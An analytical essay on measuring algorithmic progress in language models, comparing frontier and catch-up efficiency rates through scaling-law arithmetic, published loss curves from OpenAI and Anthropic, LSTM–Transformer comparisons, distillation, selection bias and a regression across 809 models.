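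With k in hand, subtracting k × ln F from a model's capability gives its b. Among the models at the capability frontier, b rose by Δb = 0.297 a year. To match a recipe that is better by Δb, an old recipe needs more compute, F′ instead of F:

k × ln F′ + b = k × ln F + b + Δb

Solving for the ratio gives F′ / F = e^(Δb / k), and e^(0.297 / 0.168) is 5.9, or about 6× a year.

The capability of the best models rose 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which helps to check this figure. If better recipes contributed 0.297 of that, compute contributed the other 0.253. At k = 0.168, this corresponds to compute growing 4.5× a year, close to the 5× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Effective compute at the frontier would then have grown about 26× a year, with 4.5× from compute and 6× from recipes.

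Ho and colleagues got a rate of 6× a year when they followed the most capable models and 9× when they followed the models with the best recipes. Only the 6× figure fits the definition of frontier algorithmic progress, because the recipe with the highest b may belong to a small model that does very well for its compute but is far below the capability frontier. The 9× figure resembles a catch-up rate in this respect. It is also just as prone to false records. Underestimating a model's compute tenfold makes its b 0.39 units too high, which is more than a year of progress at 9× (0.37 units).

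Small changes in k have a large effect on the result because the formula divides by k, and because k also determines how much of the rise in capability is attributed to the recipe rather than to compute. The table below gives the yearly factor for other values of k, keeping the rise in capability at 0.55 units a year and the growth in compute at 4.5×.

| k | Capability added by 10× compute | Frontier algorithmic progress per year |
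|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 22× |
| 0.14 | 0.32 | 11× |
| 0.168 | 0.39 | 6× |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 3.5× |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 2× |

Data from twelve models, all from one company, do not determine k precisely enough to exclude many of these rows. The capability trend is also uncertain. With k at 0.168, its interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year corresponds to algorithmic progress of 3× to 12×.

### Whitfill's objection

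Parker Whitfill, an economist, has objected that estimates of this kind suffer from selection bias because they assume compute is unrelated to the quality of a developer's recipe. A company with a better recipe may find it easier to raise money for a large training run and have more reason to attempt one. Outsiders cannot see everything that makes the recipe good, such as how the company filtered its data. The large models then do well partly because of their recipes, but the statistical fit attributes that advantage to compute. This makes the estimated return to compute too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

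The bias could also go the other way. If developers with weaker recipes spend extra compute to keep up, as many people suspect xAI did with Grok 3, compute looks less useful than it is, so algorithmic progress looks faster than it is.

The table shows roughly how much selection could affect the estimated rate. If selection had raised the estimate of k to 0.168 from a true value of 0.14, the real rate would be 11× a year instead of 6×. If it had lowered the estimate from a true 0.20, the real rate would be 3.5× a year.

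Using families of models partly protects against this problem, because the recipe changes little between a small Llama and a large one. The 2024 estimate lacks this protection because it pools models from many developers. Suppose compute in that dataset had grown 5× a year and recipes had improved 2.7× a year, so that effective compute grew 13.5× a year. If the true return to compute were 20% lower than the fit implied, the same improvement in loss would require effective compute to grow 26× a year, and the part due to recipes would rise from 2.7× to 5.2×.

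### When the frontier speeds up

Many people judge the pace of algorithmic progress by how quickly the best models improve, which is much easier to measure. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more computation when answering. Estimates of training compute don't include this extra computation, so in the formula C = k × ln F + b, its effect ends up in b and looks like a better recipe. We therefore can't conclude that recipes began improving more than twice as fast.

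The frontier trend can also change because a different company takes the lead, as the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the same index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. The industry trend sped up both times because it followed whichever company was leading. Many observers credit the 2025 speed-up to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead have come from the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year later. If so, the second speed-up reflects the spread of a method OpenAI already had, not faster discovery of new ones.

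### Thirteen base models from OpenAI

Pretraining loss avoids some of these complications because researchers measure it on the base model, before any reinforcement learning or written reasoning. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that the models had not seen in training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the record, with loss falling 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the underlying values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace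 and less than one at the later.

The sevenfold ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on its work. The steep line also covers only about nine months.

A straight line does not fit the earlier period very well either. The drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is about as large as the fitted line's fall from late 2022 to February 2026. After that drop the record is nearly flat, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3.

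Recipes at OpenAI probably did not stand still for three years and then improve seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute reduces loss by less and less each year, so progress should have slowed. For loss to fall seven times faster, effective compute would have to grow at least seven times faster in orders of magnitude per year. If it had been growing 15× a year before 2026, from 5× more compute and 3× better recipes, it would have to grow about 170 million× a year afterwards, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, it would now have to grow about 17× a year, which would be ordinary for the industry, so by this arithmetic the flat years are the anomaly.

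### Stored-up research and a delayed scale-up

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw offers an explanation for the flat years. gw writes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot, the company had a new model, internally called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that about five or six months separate Spud from the pre-training behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually guess that the largest training runs take three to four months. By these estimates, OpenAI had time to fix the problem, apply the accumulated research, and train one or more larger models with compute it already had.

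gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. It does fit the arithmetic better than a sudden acceleration in research. It is also hard to test, because it relies on an executive's remark, a belief about OpenAI's failed training runs, and guesses about dates.

If the account is right, both halves of the record misstate frontier algorithmic progress. Researchers kept improving the recipe in 2024 and 2025, but no large base model used the improvements, so the rate looked close to zero. In 2026 successive models used them, along with more compute, and the rate looked enormous. Averaging over the four years gives a fall of about 0.05 a year. This average depends less on when OpenAI applied its research, but it still combines the effects of recipe and compute.

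The measurements themselves have also drawn criticism from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen code is small. Ord also argues that newer models train on more code, so they would predict code better even if they had improved at nothing else. Ivanov tested open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and it made little difference which one he used. This weakens Ord's second criticism, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of open models did.

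Another concern is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict, so a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the figures could hide some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat years look flatter than they were. The switch could not have caused the fall in 2026, because it happened in 2024.

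### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's record. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the loss values.

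This is some evidence for gw's account. If a general leap in training methods had caused OpenAI's sharp bend, its closest competitor should show a similar bend. A company that had kept scaling up its pre-training would show a smoother decline. However, a failure specific to OpenAI cannot explain Anthropic's apparent speed-up, if it is real.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. His caveats concern Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits on loss, which no company would pass until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes two of the problems Anthropic raised. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting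 time finding better ways to train.

Both caveats also affect measurement. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss, so a loss curve doesn't capture the gains from that part of training. A company that improves its methods but limits its largest training runs makes algorithmic progress that can't be seen in any of its models. Once it lifts that limit, its loss curve could bend as OpenAI's did in 2026.

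### No matching break in the capability indexes

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026, though capability might be expected to speed up if loss began to fall so much faster. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Both indexes let models write at length, so they reflect the two abilities together.

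The METR researchers think the balance between gains from better base models and gains from longer reasoning has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Consistent with this, GPT-4o and o3, one of the company's early reasoning models, have about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At the frontier's usual pace since 2024, a 22-point gain takes about a year and a half. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, and if gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time, the overall trend could have stayed straight.

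METR publishes such notes with less review than its research reports, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. It requires one source of progress to have weakened at about the time the other grew stronger, which would be a coincidence. Researchers could test it by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is correct, scores under that limit should start rising faster in 2026, when the improvement in loss also speeds up.

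### Data that would separate compute from recipe

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted against training FLOP instead of release dates. Two models trained with similar compute at different dates would then give a direct estimate of how much the training recipe improved. Even one compute estimate for each of the 13 models would show whether the years of flat loss lacked larger training runs.

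When two models differ in compute, separating the gains from compute and from the recipe also requires a curve of the older recipe's loss against compute. Suppose a company's old model had a loss of 0.90 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and smaller runs of the same recipe indicate that it would reach 0.86 with 10²⁶. If the new model uses 10²⁶ FLOP and reaches 0.78, then compute accounts for 0.04 of the improvement and the recipe for 0.08. If the curve also shows how much compute the old recipe would need to reach 0.78, dividing that amount by 10²⁶ gives G.

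Companies probably have such curves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish data that would let outsiders assess it. Frequent comparisons would keep the extrapolations short, because a recipe from last quarter needs far less scaling up to reach the current frontier than one from 2020. Multiplying the gains from successive comparisons would then give a long-run rate without anyone having to train a long-obsolete recipe at full size.

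Knowing when researchers finished each improvement would help distinguish new discoveries from stored-up ones. Loss figures should come from text that is too recent for any model to have trained on and that covers more than code, and they should be corrected for differences between tokenizers, as in Ivanov's study. For finished models, researchers also need records of the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the number of tokens each model used in testing.

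Publishing all this would help the companies' competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can use OpenAI's loss record alone to see more clearly where the company stands. If OpenAI also published the compute behind each model, competitors could judge how good its training recipe is.

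## Why the two rates differ

Direct measurements of catch-up progress give rates of 10× to 57× a year, while the formula based on the most capable models gives about 6× a year for frontier progress. Errors in the data may explain some of that gap, but the two rates can differ even when every measurement is perfect. The reasons are easiest to see by starting with the case where the rates are equal.

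### Parallel lines

Suppose capability follows C = k × ln F + b, and over a year better recipes raise b by Δb without changing k. Let G be the factor of extra compute that the old recipe would need to match the new frontier model, which used F₁. Let H be the factor by which the new recipe cuts the compute needed to match the old frontier model, which used F₀. Then:

frontier: k × ln(G × F₁) + b = k × ln F₁ + b + Δb

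catch-up: k × ln(F₀ / H) + b + Δb = k × ln F₀ + b

result: G = H = e^(Δb / k)

F₀ and F₁ cancel out, so the factor is the same for the smallest model and the largest. The same equality holds for any curve of capability against the logarithm of compute, straight or not, as long as a better recipe only shifts the curve sideways.

The two rates differ if a method helps more at one scale than at another, if developers who are behind can use something that the leaders could not, or if the models that set records are unusual for their time.

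### Gains that grow with compute

Take two recipes that perform equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, after which the new one gains more from each increase in compute:

old: C = log₁₀ F − 20

new: C = 1.25 × (log₁₀ F − 20)

A new model trained with 10²² FLOP has a capability of 2.5. The old recipe would need 10^22.5 FLOP to match it, so the gain is about 3×. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a capability of 7.5. The old recipe would need 10^27.5 FLOP to match that, so the gain is 32×.

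The catch-up calculation starts from the old model instead. An old model trained with 10^22 FLOP has a capability of 2. The new recipe reaches the same capability with 10^21.6 FLOP, a 2.5× reduction in compute.

| Compute | Extra compute the old recipe needs to match a new model of this size | Saving when the new recipe matches an old model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3.2× | 2.5× |
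| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10× | 6.3× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32× | 16× |

The frontier figure is larger in every row. The gap widens when the two figures come from different rows, as they often do. If the largest models use 10²⁶ FLOP and researchers measure catch-up on models trained with 10²² FLOP, the same improvement counts as 32× at the frontier and 2.5× in catch-up. In the extreme case, the old recipe levels off below the new model's capability and could not match it with any amount of compute, so the frontier gain is infinite while the catch-up saving stays finite.

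With a steeper line, frontier progress also depends on which recipe is used as the reference. If a developer adopts the new recipe at 10²² FLOP and then scales it to 10²⁶ without changing anything else, the gain over the original recipe rises from 3.2× to 32×. But if each year's recipe is compared with the previous year's, the gain is 3.2× in the year of the switch and 1× every year after. Both are reasonable ways to define frontier progress, yet by 10²⁶ FLOP the cumulative gains differ by a factor of ten.

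### LSTMs and Transformers

The best evidence that slopes really change comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time and was a leading design for language models before the Transformer arrived in 2017. They trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text, with up to about 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Then they fitted

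L − 1.9 = A / F^α

where L is the loss, F is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. At a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a loss of 4.4, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the Transformer, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77× for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. For comparison, they cite a single figure of about 60× from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

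Most of the other innovations tested gave small gains that hardly varied with scale. A newer way of encoding word positions improved efficiency by 1.44×, a newer activation function by 1.17×, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Based on the separate results, reversing four of the later changes at once should have reduced efficiency by 3.55×, but it reduced it by only 1.33×. The Transformer with those changes reversed had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Older components may do worse in a modern model than they did in an older one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. In total, the scale-independent changes tested improved efficiency by less than 10×.

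The second large scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most additional compute into bigger networks, while the 2022 rule from Hoffmann's group increases parameters and text in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

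They extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier of 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Of this, 352× comes from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows the 2020 rule, and their formula gives another 3.7× for the change of rule. The remaining factor of about 2.6× matches the product of 1.3× for the smaller changes and 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only part of the model. They take the 2× from other studies.

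*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, by their estimate. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, which they did not test, or many small improvements. If they are right, developers needed only two large discoveries and a lot more compute to produce what looks like steady exponential progress. Companies that could afford the largest training runs would also have gained the most.

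### Five orders of magnitude

The weak point is the extrapolation. An earlier version extrapolated from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP to get a figure of more than 20,000×, which Epoch AI described as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude." The revised estimate stops at 10²² FLOP, but the largest LSTM in the experiments used only about 10¹⁷, so the gap is still five orders of magnitude. A difference in slope that holds for tiny networks might shrink or grow long before 10²² FLOP.

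Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes. When they kept the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Tuning also makes the estimate uncertain. The LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when they stopped using dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM's slope. Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture affects the slope. One found steeper scaling for Transformers in speech models, while another found little difference between Transformers and LSTM hybrids.

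The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. The gain grew from 7.9× to 29× within the range of the experiments, so this increase doesn't depend on extrapolation.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used figures from an earlier version to show how this affects rates of progress. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over the LSTM reached 21,400× along the compute frontier, or 3.5× a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have been only 155×, or 1.9× a year. Someone limited to small training runs would have seen about half as much progress, in orders of magnitude, as someone at the frontier. Most of the 155× comes from the switch to Transformers, so the rate at fixed compute would be much lower after that switch.

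Forethought argues that these numbers may understate how much scale matters, because the gain from mixture-of-experts networks probably isn't a constant 2×. One study estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and another estimated 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain increased with compute.

Josephson (2025) makes a related argument with a different definition in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* His team at the University of Chicago's XLab called an innovation compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at small scale and becomes useful only with a lot of compute. They tested several innovations on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together saved 3.5× in compute. From published work, they estimated that the Transformer saves 10× to 50× at large scale.

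These results are weaker evidence for changing slopes because the team ran its tests at only one size and relied on the literature for the rest. Part of the 3.5× may not be a saving in FLOP, because one of the three innovations, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. The team's main example of compute dependence, multi-query attention, saves memory, which matters more in large models. But the team estimates its saving in training compute at 1×, or no saving, so it would not affect either rate as measured in FLOP.

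All of this evidence concerns pretraining loss, which is only part of what makes a finished model capable. Ho and colleagues provide a rough check on finished models. They grouped models that used similar amounts of training compute and measured how quickly the best capability in each group rose. If gains grew with compute, the groups with the most compute should have improved fastest. The rates were 0.9 to 1.6 units a year around 10²³ FLOP, 0.3 around 10²⁴, 0.2 to 0.4 just above 10²⁵, and 1.2 around 4 × 10²⁶, where each group had only three models. These rates show no steady trend, and Ho and colleagues consider the data too limited to settle the question.

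Scale dependence cannot fully explain fast progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Gains that shrink with compute

A new recipe can also have a flatter line than the old one. Suppose it gives C = 0.8 × (log₁₀ F − 20) + 1.2, and the old recipe is the same as before. The old recipe would need 6.3 times as much compute to match the new one at 10²² FLOP, but only the same amount at 10²⁶. Researchers who measured catch-up on small models would see rapid progress that did not help the frontier.

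Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, according to Epoch AI. Filtering the training data may be one of them, since a study that Forethought cites found that filtering helped less as compute grew.

The Llama models provide weak evidence of the same thing. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.41 and 0.46 units of capability in the first two families, but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, which had the newest recipe. If the Llama 3.1 slope is right, and the newer recipe is better at the sizes Meta trained, its advantage is greatest in the small models. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low figure and were suspicious of it. Each slope is based on four models, so the difference could easily be noise.

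Changing slopes can therefore make frontier progress faster or slower than catch-up progress, depending on whether the most important new methods work best at scale or mainly help small models.

### Learning from a stronger model

Once a model has some capability, other developers can train a smaller model on its outputs, a process called distillation. The smaller model can then reach that capability with less compute, not counting the compute that went into the original model, or "teacher". The first model to reach the capability had no such teacher. According to Epoch AI, if the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can shift the compute curve to the left, so that existing capabilities take less compute to reach, but it doesn't give anyone a more capable model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

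In the formula, the follower gets a bonus d on top of Δb, but only while it is below the teacher's level. The catch-up factor becomes e^((Δb + d) / k), while the frontier factor stays at e^(Δb / k). With k at 0.168, a bonus of 0.2 units multiplies the catch-up factor by 3.3. If recipes alone improve 6× a year, catch-up over the first year is about 20×.

The bonus comes only once for each capability level, so its effect on the annual rate depends on how long researchers follow that level. With the same numbers, the measured rate would be 65× a year over six months, 11× over two years, and 9× over three years. This may be one reason the longest catch-up lines on the Artificial Analysis index gave much lower rates than the steepest one, which covered less than seven months. Any one-time saving raises the annual rate more over a short period than over a long one, whether or not a teacher was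 involved.

Some evidence suggests that distillation is not the main reason the two rates differ. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimate for the capability frontier only from 6× to 5× a year and hardly changed the estimates for the models with the best recipes. But developers often don't reveal whether they distilled a model, so both versions of the analysis probably included some distilled models.

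Leaders and followers are also less distinct than the argument suggests, because a leading company can use its own large model as a teacher. Ho and colleagues think that OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it came out, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. If so, frontier progress includes some distillation too.

### Known goals and published methods

A developer who sees that a rival's model can do something knows that the goal is reachable and roughly what kind of approach works. The leader had to choose an approach without knowing either. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Epoch AI attributes this to generally fast progress, probably with a good deal of distillation, but notes that distillation doesn't account for all of Chinese developers' catching up.

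This knowledge has a limited effect on measured compute, because training compute covers the run that produced the model and leaves out failed experiments. A follower who avoids ten of these experiments saves a lot of money, but the final run takes just as many FLOP unless the recipe is also better. Followers reduce the measured figure by copying the methods themselves.

Copying matters most for methods whose value appears only at scale. Josephson argues that developers with a lot of compute are better placed to find these, because a method that looks useless in a small test may turn out to be the most valuable. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, more than most independent researchers can get. Either way, a follower can adopt a published method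 without repeating the tests.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a follower can gain by combining methods. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the difference to a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and less precise arithmetic. Other groups had published mixture-of-experts designs years earlier. Less precise arithmetic makes operations faster but does not reduce their number, so it does not lower training compute measured in FLOP.

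Over a long period, copying alone should not make catch-up progress much faster than frontier progress. If a leader invents a method and everyone adopts it a year later, both rates eventually include the same gain. Catch-up progress is faster in the long run only if followers can combine methods from several leaders who keep secrets from one another, or if the methods help small models more than large ones. Nobody appears to have measured the size of either effect.

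### Expensive pioneers and cheap followers

The derivation at the start assumes that every developer has the same recipe at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. He also describes how a company with better algorithms might release the leading model after training it on a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more. A rival with a worse recipe can compete only by spending heavily.

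If a company that uses a lot of compute is the first to reach a capability level, its compute use becomes the starting point for measuring catch-up. This seems to have happened with Grok 3. Even a company with an excellent training recipe has little reason to save compute when it is trying to be first. It may train for longer than necessary or skip tuning that would have reduced the compute it needed. The next company can then use less compute just by avoiding that waste.

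Ho and colleagues come closest to comparing the two frontiers directly. They report rates of 6× a year for the most capable models and 9× a year for those with the best recipes. They also repeated the comparison with different estimates of k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rate, most capable models | Yearly rate, best recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 8× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 4× |
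| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 30× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7× | 3.5× |

The best recipes improved faster in four of the five rows. However, the rows draw on much the same models, so they count as one piece of evidence, and most of the uncertainty ranges overlap. The choice of k also matters far more than the choice of frontier. Still, one would expect this direction if the most capable models often come from developers who spend freely.

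Whitfill's argument also raises doubts about the older rate of about 3× a year. The exponent that links loss to the amount of training data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the study may have overstated the logarithmic rate ninefold. Correcting for that would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1× and make the gap between frontier and catch-up progress much larger.

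But the experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, while the 2024 study's exponent applies to the whole loss because the study mostly left out the irreducible part. If a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 0.4 comes from limited data, an exponent of 0.37 on that part appears as about 0.06 on the whole loss. The yearly improvement shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of improvement to exponent stays roughly the same. Most of the ninefold difference could arise this way, without any selection bias.

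Whitfill's simulations gave more moderate results. With a true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better recipes tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

Selection also raises the measured rate of catch-up progress. This follows from the definition, although the size of the effect here is an inference, not a published estimate. The efficiency frontier counts only the model that has reached a given capability with the least compute so far. When developers differ in efficiency, each new release is another chance of an unusually efficient model, so the minimum falls as the number of models grows, even if the average training recipe never improves.

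Suppose the compute that developers need to reach one capability level follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or about 3×. On average, the most efficient of ten models will use about 6 times less compute than a typical one. This gap grows to 13 times with 50 models and 18 times with 100. Most of the fall in compute comes early, which again makes the decline look steep when it is measured over a short period.

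At a score of 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, 51 models qualified, and the fitted compute requirement fell about 150-fold in 28 months. If the first model was typical and the spread was as above, selection alone would account for a factor of 13. The remaining factor of 11 is 2.8× a year, compared with the measured 8.6×. This calculation probably overstates the effect of selection, because many of the 51 models scored well above 20 and so used more compute than a score of 20 requires. If the standard deviation were half as large, the remaining rate would be about 5× a year.

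### Causes and evidence

| Cause | Rate it raises relative to the other | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods whose gain grows with compute | Frontier | Good for the LSTM and the Transformer at small scale; extrapolated for large models; unclear for finished models |
| Methods whose gain shrinks with compute | Catch-up, at low capability levels | Weak: practitioners' reports, one study of data filtering and an unexplained Llama 3.1 slope |
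| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Catch-up | Clear mechanism, but including known distilled models barely changed the estimates of Ho and colleagues |
| Knowing the goal is reachable and copying methods | Catch-up, mainly in the short run | Plausible, with individual examples but no measurement |
| First models that use more compute than necessary | Catch-up | Good in individual cases such as Grok 3; average size unknown |
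| Picking the cheapest of many later models | Catch-up | Follows from the definition; its size is an inference that depends on how much efficiency varies |

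## Both rates in one set of 809 models

The catch-up and frontier figures so far come from different sets of models and different capability scales, which could account for part of the gap between them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined both kinds of progress in one dataset of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers.

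### From a coefficient to a compute factor

The capability measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with up to ten answers to choose from. Mertens and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0%. They then converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), because raw scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. They calculated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted

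log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The period term measures progress shared by the whole field. It is zero for models up to September 2023, 0.702 for the nine months after that, and 0.692 for July 2024 to March 2025. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, has a separate value for each of ten major companies, measured against small developers. The residual is what remains for each individual model.

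Adding δ to the log-odds has the same effect as multiplying compute by a factor M, where

0.789 × log₁₀ M = δ, so M = 10^(δ / 0.789)

For the last period, M is 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from the last period. The standard errors are 0.128 for the period term and 0.192 for the compute coefficient. If these errors are independent, the 95% interval for M runs from about 2 to 25.

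All of that gain came between the first and second periods. The lack of gain between the second and third may be partly due to how the dataset dates fine-tuned models. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where 770 of the models derive from only 211 base models. The leaderboard dates each model by its upload, so a model fine-tuned in late 2024 from a 2023 base counts in the last period despite its older recipe.

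The same conversion gives a compute factor over small developers of about 60× for Microsoft and 2.3× for DeepSeek. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the estimates, so the estimates are weak evidence of how efficient those companies are.

### The two comparisons

Mertens and colleagues compared the best-scoring model in the first period with the best in the last. They also compared the first major-developer model to pass 15% with the one that later passed it with the least compute. The table splits each change in log-odds into its parts.

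| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Least compute for 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change due to compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

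At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself would have raised the score by more than the whole observed gain. The 80–90% figure is compute's share of each top model's score, rather than its share of the gain between them. That share rose from 77% to 88%, but it depends on where one starts counting compute. The published percentages fit a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84% with the same regression and the same two models.

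In the second comparison, the score barely changed while compute fell by a factor of 50 (10^1.7). Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally, at 0.7 and 0.8, which correspond to compute factors of roughly 7.5× and 10×. The product of these factors is more than 50 mainly because Minitron 4B also scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2.

The tenfold part is the difference in efficiency between Google, which made Flan-UL2, and Nvidia, which took the record with Minitron 4B, a model distilled from a larger one. The regression gives each developer one fixed level of efficiency for the whole period, so this part does not reflect any company improving its methods.

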